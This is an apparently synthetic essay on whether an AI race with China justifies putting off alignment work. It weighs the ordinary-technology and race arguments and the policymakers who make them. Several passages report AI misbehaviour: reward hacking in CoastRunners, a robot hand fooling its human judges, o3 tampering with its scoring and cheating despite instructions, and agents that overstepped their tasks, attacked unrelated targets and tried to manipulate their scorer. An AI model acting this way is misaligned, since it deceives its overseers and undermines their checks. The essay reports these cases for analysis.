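# Does an AI race justify putting off alignment work?

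## What are the two arguments for putting alignment off?

Alignment work is research and testing meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do some of it, but people disagree about how much they should do and whether new systems should wait for it. Those who would put it off give two reasons. The first is that AI is just another technology, so alignment does not matter much. The second is that AI is a race against rival states, usually China, and alignment would cause too much delay.

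In his 2023 Astral Codex Ten essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the American blogger Scott Alexander describes two arguments for dismissing alignment. The first is that AI will be an ordinary technology. The second is that a country that stopped to work on alignment would lose the race. Alexander complains that a lot of people "want to have it both ways" by using both. He replies that the arguments don't fit together, because if AI is "just another technology", then "we don't need to worry about" losing the race. He adds that alignment matters most in exactly the cases where somebody does have to win a race, and that in those cases "you really want to worry about alignment". Alexander doesn't name anyone who makes both arguments, and he opens the essay with a disclaimer that he is no AI policy person. His criticism therefore can't be accepted on his authority, and the arguments need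 to be set out in full.

He gives each of them about a sentence. With the missing steps put in, the ordinary-technology argument runs like this:

1. AI will develop and spread as electricity or computers did, through many small improvements over years.
2. When a technology arrives in that way, people find its faults in use and mend them before any fault becomes a catastrophe.
3. Research done ahead of time is worth much only against faults that people could not mend later.
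4. Therefore alignment work matters little, and it can wait.

Alexander's sentence contains only the first premise and the conclusion. The conclusion doesn't follow without something like premises 2 and 3, because electricity did kill people and somebody had to work out how to insulate a wire.

For the race argument most of the premises are already in print. Two philosophers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list four assumptions behind the view that a state should race. They do so in order to attack the view, though they grant much of it for the sake of argument. Their four assumptions are premises 1 to 4 here:

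1. AI at least as able as skilled people in nearly all mental work is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls such AI while rivals do not can dominate those rivals.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets into that position.
4. A rival state is racing to build such AI, or probably will.
5. Alignment work takes time, and enough of it to let the rival get there first.
6. Therefore alignment work must wait.

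Premise 5 turns a case for speed into a case against alignment work. It is a quantitative claim that depends on how many weeks alignment work would take and how many months of lead the country has. Premise 3 concerns national self-interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that showing a country *morally* ought to race would also require showing that its victory would be much better for the world.

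### What a misaligned system does

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the standard example. In 2016, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and his colleagues trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards whatever earns more. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets grow back. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

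The program did what its makers had rewarded, which was slightly different from what they wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model finds a shortcut that scores well in training or in a test without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

One obvious remedy is to have people judge the results instead of using a score. Dharna and colleagues describe researchers who tried this with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects. The judges saw the scene from a single camera, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed that particular trick by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

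An agent can also learn the wrong thing from a correct reward. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that over 100 experts helped prepare, cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had always earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go to the spot.

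Modern language models cheat too, and stupidity doesn't explain it, as it could in these toy cases, where the boat program had no notion of what a race is. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports on o3, an OpenAI model that METR, a nonprofit, was testing on programming and research tasks. Asked to write a fast program, o3 interfered with the scoring instead of doing the work. METR asked it ten times whether this plan kept to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, METR added an instruction not to cheat, and o3 still cheated in most runs. METR knew of only one case of a human tester doing anything similar, though the testers had a financial incentive to score well.

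The rate of cheating varied from 0.7 per cent of runs across one large set of tasks to every run on one research task. METR thought the cheating fairly harmless, because anyone who looked could see it. It worried more that penalising every cheat a monitor catches, the natural remedy, may produce a model that cheats where the monitor does not catch it. This risk is a large part of why alignment requires research and can't be achieved just by correcting each fault as it is found.

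Newer models still have the fault. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested the most capable models of the day on small text puzzles with a visible score and a hidden safety objective. In several of the puzzles, the models scored well but failed on the hidden objective. Missing an unstated aim is a milder fault than o3's, but developers face it whenever they cannot write down everything they want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that loophole-finding is now a leading concern among people who build tests for AI systems, because it makes the test results harder to trust.

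### The terms in the race argument

Premise 1 describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as able as skilled people in nearly all mental work. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it more strictly, as AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every field.) Superintelligence is AI far more capable than AGI.

Premise 2 describes what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination", as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote him. The argument is that AGI could do most or all labour, that many AGI systems together could speed up science and industry enormously, and that the resulting economic and technical superiority then becomes military superiority. In their version, the advantage goes to whoever *controls* AGI, which is a stronger condition than having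 built it.

A fast takeoff is the clearest example of how a lead of a few months could grow into world domination. In a fast takeoff, AI improves AI, and roughly human-level AI gives way to far more powerful AI within days or months. Alexander pictures someone going to bed with China six months ahead of the United States and waking to find that China has fusion power, nanotechnology and starships. He doubts this will happen, because computing power often limits progress and a better program doesn't provide more chips. If it did happen, he thinks developers would have no chance to debug one version before a vastly stronger one replaced it.

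Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) shows that some definitions stress the failure of human oversight, while others stress AI systems that actively undermine it. The paper adds that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, if the disruption is bad enough. People usually suspect a misaligned system as the cause, but Bengio and colleagues note that someone could also deliberately build or instruct a system to escape control.

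They call the likelihood, nature and timing of such an outcome uncertain, and in February 2026 they judged that AI systems could not yet work on their own for long enough to bring it about. Some of the evidence has changed since then. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's account of an episode in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks, launched cyber operations against unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system that was scoring them. The episode did little tangible damage and fell far short of a permanent loss of control, but it makes the example of the boat in the lagoon look more serious.

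### Three things that people call delay

Both arguments treat alignment as something that delays AI, but "delay" can mean at least three things. It can mean alignment work itself, in which a company uses researchers, computing power and weeks of time to make a system do what people intend instead of making it more capable. It can mean safety rules, which legally require AI developers to take steps such as testing, disclosure and incident reporting. Or it can mean a pause, in which developers temporarily stop building more capable systems or slow down a great deal.

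An announcement on 30 November 2026 involved all three: delay through alignment work, safety rules and a general pause. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety and related teams, and that more than 100 other employees would follow, while smaller-scale internal research continued. Amodei also asked for safety rules, including compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he rejected a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

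So Amodei used the race argument against a pause and also delayed his own company's model for the sake of alignment. These positions are consistent, though he did consider the delay a real sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

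Others want the pause that Amodei refused. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Such a pause would not replace alignment work. According to NDTV Profit's summary, Amodei thinks a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use the time to strengthen safeguards, and he lists alignment research as one of the uses. Delaying a model's release also does not necessarily slow development. A company can hold a finished model back from the public while it runs safety tests, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count this as pacing, because the company's capabilities keep growing internally.

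People in the debate often switch from one meaning to another without noticing. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to a later essay by Alexander, describes that essay as a defence of "AI safety work" and then lists, as one of the essay's main points, how little "safety regulations" add to the cost of training. These are separate costs, because a law could be expensive to obey and do nothing for alignment, and a company could spend heavily on alignment without any law requiring it.

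The ordinary-technology argument, as Alexander reports it, counts directly against alignment work, because the research is not worth much if the danger is small. It would also remove the main reason for a pause and for any law written to address loss of control. It doesn't count against the kind of safety rules that cars and electrical goods already have to meet.

In public, people mostly use the race argument against pauses and safety rules rather than against alignment work. When someone asked Donald Trump in September 2026 whether he would support slowing AI development over safety and cybersecurity fears, he cited China and said "Whoever wins AI wins". The News International, which reports the exchange in *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), adds that the AI industry has used the same argument for years to hold off regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define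 racing broadly enough to cover alignment work too. On their definition, a racing state should avoid slowing its own AI development, whether through rules it imposes or restraint it chooses, and alignment work that delays a model would count as chosen restraint. But premise 5 needs separate support for each kind of delay. A year-long national halt might well give a rival the lead, but we still wouldn't know whether six weeks of alignment work would.

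Three questions remain. Is each argument sound on its own? Can anyone consistently hold both? How much time and money does alignment work take in practice, and how much does it let a rival gain?

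## Who makes these arguments, and does anyone make both?

At least two prominent Americans have claimed, each within a single piece of writing, both that AI is ordinary and that it is a race. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, did so in 2023, and David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, did so in 2025. The race they describe is not quite the one Alexander had in mind, though, and Sacks uses it to argue against safety rules rather than alignment work. In other cases, Alexander's complaint might fit only a coalition, in which some people think AI is ordinary, others think it is a race, and they work together because both groups want fewer restrictions. No individual member would then be inconsistent.

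### Marc Andreessen

Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that backs AI companies. In June 2023 the firm published a long essay by him on its website. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, so he was presumably writing partly for policymakers.

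In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) considers five dangers that people attribute to AI and accepts only one, that it will help bad people do bad things. He rejects the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone, arguing that AI is "math – code – computers" and that people build, own and control it. In his view, AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He compares the present fear with earlier panics about electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He also complains that people who expect a catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and can't say how anyone would know that danger was near.

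Andreessen's argument resembles the ordinary-technology argument but rests on a different premise, that software can't want anything. The ordinary-technology argument depends instead on faults appearing gradually, so that people can fix them in time. Andreessen calls AI possibly the most important thing civilisation has ever created, on a par with electricity and microchips "and probably beyond those", but he thinks its owners control it "like any other technology".

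The toaster comparison addresses the fear that AI will come alive and hate people, but not the worry about alignment, which doesn't depend on AI being alive or malicious. The CoastRunners program wasn't alive, and it still pursued the wrong goal. His demand for a testable hypothesis is fairer. METR's tests of o3 partly meet it, since anyone can check whether a model obeys an instruction not to cheat, but such tests can't show that cheating will lead to a catastrophe.

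After the five dangers, Andreessen adds another that he considers real and perhaps the scariest. "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance", he writes, and that the West does not. He says the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling populations and intends to spread that kind of AI wherever China powers 5G networks, lends money for infrastructure or supplies apps such as TikTok. He proposes the Cold War strategy he credits to Ronald Reagan: "We win, they lose." He argues that the West shouldn't let "ungrounded panics around killer AI" put it at a disadvantage, and that companies should build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can".

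Andreessen makes both arguments, and he uses the race as a reason not to dwell on a danger he has already dismissed. But in his account, China wins by exporting networks, loans and apps, not through a fast takeoff. He does want a lasting victory for the West, with its AI dominant even "inside China itself", and Fortune (2023) reported a month later that he feared China could use AI for world domination. Yet when he argues against a ban on AI, he says the technology "is like air" and will be everywhere. He doesn't explain how one country could dominate a technology that spreads so easily.

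The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, accuses Andreessen of another inconsistency. Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor with infinite patience and compassion, then insists a few pages later that AI is only code. Jacobs calls this a bait and switch. He also points out that Andreessen suspects the motives of people paid to warn about AI but never mentions how much he stands to gain if AI succeeds. That is a fair complaint about how the essay argues, but who is right doesn't depend on Andreessen's investments or a safety researcher's salary.

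Andreessen returns to competition with China in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a recorded conversation that covers it at length among other topics. According to the published summary, he argues that many of the biggest barriers to progress come from institutions, including regulation, rather than from the technology.

### David Sacks

Sacks put the two claims even closer together, in a post of about 600 words on X in August 2025, when he was Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Axios reported on the post in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, and Marginal Revolution reproduced it in *David Sacks is correct*.

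Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they had predicted a rapid takeoff in which one model would reach superintelligence and leave the rest behind. Instead, he saw the leading models getting similar scores, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and models developing different strengths. He added that models couldn't set their own objectives and that people had to keep supplying the context, writing the prompts and checking the output. He wrote twice in the same post that competition among American companies "helps America win the AI race".

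The clustering he described is decent evidence against a takeoff by a single company, at least at that date, because rivals shouldn't be able to overtake a model that is rapidly improving itself. He allowed that this could change. But clustering is poor evidence about alignment, because several companies can have misaligned models at once. METR published its findings about o3's cheating that same year.

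Sacks sounded more alarmed in 2026. At Davos in January, he warned that 1,200 different state laws could make America lose the race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism,’*). In June he said on television that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". He was objecting to "an FDA for AI", a regulator similar to the agency that approves medicines in America (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

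Then in July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat leading American models in blind tests of front-end coding, which means writing the parts of a website or app that users see. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* quotes Sacks' reaction: "This is how you lose the AI race." If AI has many competitors and none is far ahead, it isn't obvious why every month should matter.

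His statements don't support the idea that he changed his mind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* records that he was already making the race argument in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. He said that R1 showed Trump was right to cancel Joe Biden's executive order on AI. In June 2026 he still compared the fear of AI to a "moral panic" and said there was very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe. He conceded that Anthropic's Mythos model was "at the level of a cyber weapon", and he was open to acting on a problem if somebody showed him evidence of one, but he didn't give up his general view.

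He more likely means a different kind of race. His definition of winning, quoted in Transformer, is that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A technology stack is the set of chips, models and other software that a customer uses together, so Sacks is describing a contest for customers. A company or country could win it without reaching superintelligence first. On this reading he had reason to worry about Kimi K3. It was about 40 per cent cheaper, according to Axios, and Moonshot planned to let companies and governments download it and run it themselves, which could take business from American suppliers.

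On this reading, Sacks doesn't flatly contradict himself, but the reading doesn't justify all of his urgency. If companies keep overtaking one another, American companies that lose some sales to a Chinese rival may win them back with their next model. Sacks would need to add that customers who adopt Chinese systems tend to stay with them. He may believe that, but he doesn't argue for it in any of these statements.

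Kimi K3 was also weaker evidence against regulation than Sacks suggested. He complained about the push to have federal agencies approve models before release. But approval was still only a proposal, and the order Trump had signed in June set up a voluntary scheme for sharing certain models with the government. An approval rule therefore can't have slowed the American models that Kimi K3 beat. Sacks also blamed bans on new data centres, which might have had some effect. Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, agrees that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the reason. Sacks could still be right about what approval rules would do if Congress passed them.

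In these statements, Sacks objects to state laws, approval rules and pessimism, but he does not tell companies to do less alignment work. He says he would address risks "in a targeted way".

### Officials and the race argument

Other American officials mostly use the race argument without saying that AI is ordinary. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, collect examples to criticise them. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, said that America should beat China by innovating and "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". In July 2025 the White House opened its AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance", which it compared to the space race. Democrats make the argument too. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind economically,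 militarily, scientifically and educationally.

Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. Arbel and Tokson also quote his warning that if America pauses to work on safety, its people could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. stands for the People's Republic of China). Enslavement is far worse than losing customers to Moonshot, so Vance needs a much stronger account of what would follow from a Chinese lead. He was also talking about a pause, whereas Cruz was talking about regulation.

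Pete Hegseth is the only official discussed here who applied the race argument to alignment by name. In the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), which he sent to senior military leaders on 9 January, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. He also set up a board that can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

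Hegseth admits a risk but judges that slowness is riskier; he doesn't say that alignment is unimportant. His argument at least has the right form, but he estimates neither risk and doesn't define alignment. He was also writing about how quickly the armed forces should adopt finished models, not about how long a company should spend making a model safe. He expects AI to "re-define the character of military affairs", so he doesn't treat it as ordinary. In June Trump extended a similar approach to the intelligence agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes his new national security memorandum as a shift from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

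Trump comes closer than Cruz, Vance or Hegseth to making both arguments, since he appealed to the race and dismissed the dangers in the same conversation with reporters. On a trip to Ireland in September 2026, one day after Amodei had asked the industry to slow down, he said that whoever wins AI wins. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that he also said guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen".

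He dismissed the dangers, but in November he described AI as far from ordinary. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he called it "super intelligence" in front of other leaders in Shenzhen and said it was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that people must manage very carefully. He then rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

His government was discussing AI safety with China that same week. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to meet Vice Premier He Lifeng about safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for AI emergencies. Bessent had just won a months-long internal argument over tighter limits on Chinese access to American chips, while Trump had repeatedly avoided confronting Xi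 Jinping over the AI race. Earlier talks had produced few tangible results. Still, an administration that thought every safety measure would make it lose the race would have little reason to discuss common testing standards with its main rival.

### How the race story reached Washington

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, according to Transformer. That year, China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided it was just a sales pitch.

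Technology companies soon used the story to argue against regulation. In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. Defence suppliers such as Palantir and Scale AI used the story to press for a bigger Pentagon budget for AI, and both won large contracts. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The lobbying may not explain much of that increase, because AI was also improving quickly in those years.

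Under Biden, some officials came to believe a more specific theory, that AGI was imminent, that takeoff would be fast, and that whoever got there first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. They therefore tried to keep advanced chips out of China. Transformer traces part of this theory's influence to think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. If that is right, people who took the dangers of AI very seriously helped to popularise the race. Transformer discloses that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder.

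Several of Trump's advisers still talk about an AI race but reject the idea that AGI is imminent. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, called that idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". These advisers use Sacks's definition of winning, which is getting other countries to use American hardware, software and standards. Two officials can therefore agree that America must win the AI race when one means building AGI first and the other means selling more chips and software. This shift in meaning helps explain how people who reject a fast takeoff can still talk as if months were decisive.

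Companies have kept applying the slogan to new laws. In 2024 California's legislators considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen's firm paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Some of the testing the bill required would have been alignment work, so this campaign did concern alignment. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race and argued against separate state laws. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to Trump on the AI Action Plan and used the rivalry to support every policy it wanted, including looser copyright limits on training data.

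Transformer accepts that some of these people sincerely believe what they say. The money at stake is a good reason to check the race argument's premises, particularly when people also use the same premise to argue for military contracts, data centres and copyright exemptions. But we can't tell from the money whether those premises are false.

### People who hold one position

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, hold the ordinary-technology view but don't argue that one country must win an AI race. They call AI a "normal technology" and expect it to transform society over decades. They worry about competitors putting unsafe AI to use, but they see this as a reason to regulate rather than to hurry.

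Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, holds the opposite combination. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* he argued that AI would be strategically decisive and that "the free world's very survival is at stake", as Transformer quotes him. He wanted America to spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy in order to beat China. But he also described the control of superhuman AI as an unsolved technical problem, and he valued a lead over China partly because it would leave time to work on that problem. His position therefore supports racing without supporting the neglect of alignment. (Transformer notes that he went on to found a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, so he has money in the race too.)

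Amodei's position is similar in this respect. He has warned that China could surpass America economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first, and has delayed a model for the sake of alignment. Arbel and Tokson make neither argument. They deny that the competition has a finish line and think it would be extraordinarily reckless to deploy superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it.

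Alexander was therefore right that some people want to make both arguments, but there is also a coalition whose members make different ones, and much of it is in Trump's administration. Krishnan plays down AGI, while Hegseth expects AI to transform war and Trump talks about superintelligence. The comparison below covers the clearest statements.

| Speaker | Date | Claim about AI | Claim about the race |
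|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | June 2023 | Code without goals, which people own and control | Chinese dominance is the greatest risk |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Strategically decisive, and hard to align | The free world's survival depends on it |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | A normal technology that spreads over decades | No reason to hurry |
| JD Vance | 2025 | Worrying about safety won't win the AI future | A pause could leave Americans under Chinese AI |
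| Ted Cruz | May 2025 | None in the statement quoted | America should win by innovating, without European-style rules |
| David Sacks | August 2025 | No rapid takeoff, and leading models cluster | Competition among American companies helps to win it |
| Pete Hegseth | January 2026 | It will redefine military affairs | Slowness is riskier than imperfect alignment |
| David Sacks | June and July 2026 | The fear is a "moral panic", though some models pose serious cyber risks | Every month counts |
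| Donald Trump | September and November 2026 | "Super intelligence", almost completely good | Whoever wins AI wins |

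## If AI is just another technology, does alignment stop mattering?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see no reason to hurry, but even they don't say that developers can neglect alignment. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, makes the most careful case for treating AI as an ordinary technology. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They see AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they think this will take neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

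Only the claim about breakthroughs challenges the case for alignment work. If people can control AI with methods they already have, the money spent on aligning a future superintelligence might do more good elsewhere. This is a better argument than Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster, because it doesn't depend on whether software can want anything.

### Why AI might spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often conflate. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations adapt to it. A set of slides by Narayanan, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example. Language models came first, then code editors built on them, and then individuals began using AI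 to make simple apps. In the last stage, as people adapt to the technology, software might become extremely personalised. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden jump in what models can do needn't cause a sudden jump in economic effects.

Safety concerns account for much of what limits the speed of AI adoption in dangerous work. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients shows why buyers are wary of anything more complicated. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed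 antibiotics, so in testing it used information that wouldn't be available when a hospital needed the prediction.

Driverless cars faced a similar limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, practised chess against itself and within a few hours played better than any human. Driverless cars also improve through practice, but the process took more than two decades because developers couldn't let an unreliable car practise freely on public roads.

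Organisations are slow to change as well. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same lag in AI. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

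All of this supports the premise that AI will develop and spread gradually, but it also makes that premise harder to use as a reason to neglect alignment. AI spreads slowly in medicine partly because hospitals and regulators insist on testing it. Anyone who expects slow change for this reason is assuming that safety work will continue, so they can't also use slow change as a reason to drop it.

Critics reject the premise that AI is like earlier technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including slow diffusion and the speed limits on AI progress. (Members of the project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of imminent superintelligence, which Scott Alexander co-authored.) In *ai is not normal technology*, a writer on the forum LessWrong grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI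 continuous with earlier technologies. That is fair as a point of logic, because the speed at which firms adopt today's tools tells us little about what much better ones could do. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they assume AI's similarity to earlier technologies in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary, so much depends on the current evidence.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think capability leads to a loss of control only if it also brings power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. Many alignment researchers assume that very capable systems will get power, and they try to make sure the systems use it as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from getting so much power.

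They would do it largely with methods from other kinds of engineering. Auditors can check how well a system serves its stated purpose, both before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitors can alert a person when the system starts behaving oddly. A fail-safe returns the system to a safe state when it malfunctions, and a circuit breaker halts it when some measurement passes a limit. Under the principle of least privilege, which comes from computer security, a system gets access only to what its task requires. Engineers can also design software so that people can undo an AI system's actions.

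Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to trust AI only gradually. Suppose somebody sends a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) goes further and claims that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

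Part of the doubt about alignment in "AI as Normal Technology" concerns misuse. A persuasive email looks the same whether a marketer or a fraudster asks for it, so the model writing it has no way to distinguish them. The paper concludes that email filters, browser warnings and staff training will do more against fraud than a model that tries to guess who is asking. That seems right as a limit on what alignment can do about malicious users, but it doesn't address a system that pursues something its users never asked for.

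They call the catastrophic form of that second danger "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could find out. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is uncertain but not speculative in this sense, because no amount of measurement will tell us now whether it will happen.

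If catastrophic misalignment is like the asteroid, however, somebody needs to measure the risk. The AI Futures Project objects to creating a category of speculative risk and then giving it low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection, since astronomers could stop worrying about YR4 only because they had kept observing it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they want more public funding for research on AI's risks. They also call the search for designs less prone to gaming their instructions "an important research direction".

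"AI as Normal Technology" also relies on alignment work to deal with deception. A deceptive system might behave well under test and badly once it has more power. The paper calls this "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", which developers should address both before and after release. One reason it gives is that developers can look inside a system for signs of deception, an advantage that opponents in a war usually lack. But it adds that the size of this advantage depends on how much developers invest in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Good interpretability tools take time to develop, so researchers have to start work before anyone needs them.

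The disagreement is smaller than the slogan "control without alignment" suggests. Fail-safes and restricted access limit what a system can do regardless of its goals, so they aren't alignment work. But auditing whether a system pursues its intended goals is alignment work, and so is research on deception. Narayanan and Kapoor would devote fewer resources to making a superintelligence safe by design and more to everything around the model. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad that people were researching them.

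How much we can rely on outside controls depends on how capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people using AI. If they are right, human overseers with good tools can keep up. But if AI does become much more capable than that, the people designing the fail-safes may not foresee how a system could get round them, and its goals matter much more.

### What other ordinary technologies need

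Medicines and aircraft are ordinary technologies, and nobody concludes that their safety can wait. A company must test a new medicine in trials and get a regulator's approval before selling it. Aircraft makers must satisfy regulators before a new design carries passengers, and airlines keep inspecting their planes afterwards. In the early decades of cars, people didn't think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility. That changed, and today's safety standards took about a century of work.

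The ordinary-technology argument is partly right about these cases. People learned a lot about safety by watching things fail, which was possible because the failures were limited. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading probably contributed to a steep fall in share prices, which led to new curbs such as circuit breakers that halt trading. Nobody had to foresee the crash for the remedy to be useful. If AI fails in the same limited way, there is less need to solve every problem in advance.

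But fixing a fault in an AI system is often alignment work, as METR's worry about simply penalising each cheat suggests. The argument for waiting until faults appear also no longer justifies delay, because they had appeared in CoastRunners by 2016 and in o3 by 2025.

Rohit Krishnan argues in Strange Loop Canon that alignment is part of building a useful product. He gives little weight to the idea that AI will improve itself without people involved, and he doubts the value of many proposed safety rules. Even so, he thinks a lot of AI safety is "good old fashioned engineering work". A company has to make a model do what people ask, and stop it from inventing facts or flattering its users, because otherwise it doesn't have much of a product. He suggests that this work might simply be called "product".

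Narayanan and Kapoor have some evidence that customers and regulators reward companies that take care over safety. Among companies developing driverless cars, Waymo had a strong safety culture and got ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and then fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its driverless-car unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause these results. They also discuss Tesla, whose outcome they leave open. Four companies are too few to prove that safety made the difference, but losing a licence is a fairly direct way for a company with poor safety to lose its lead.

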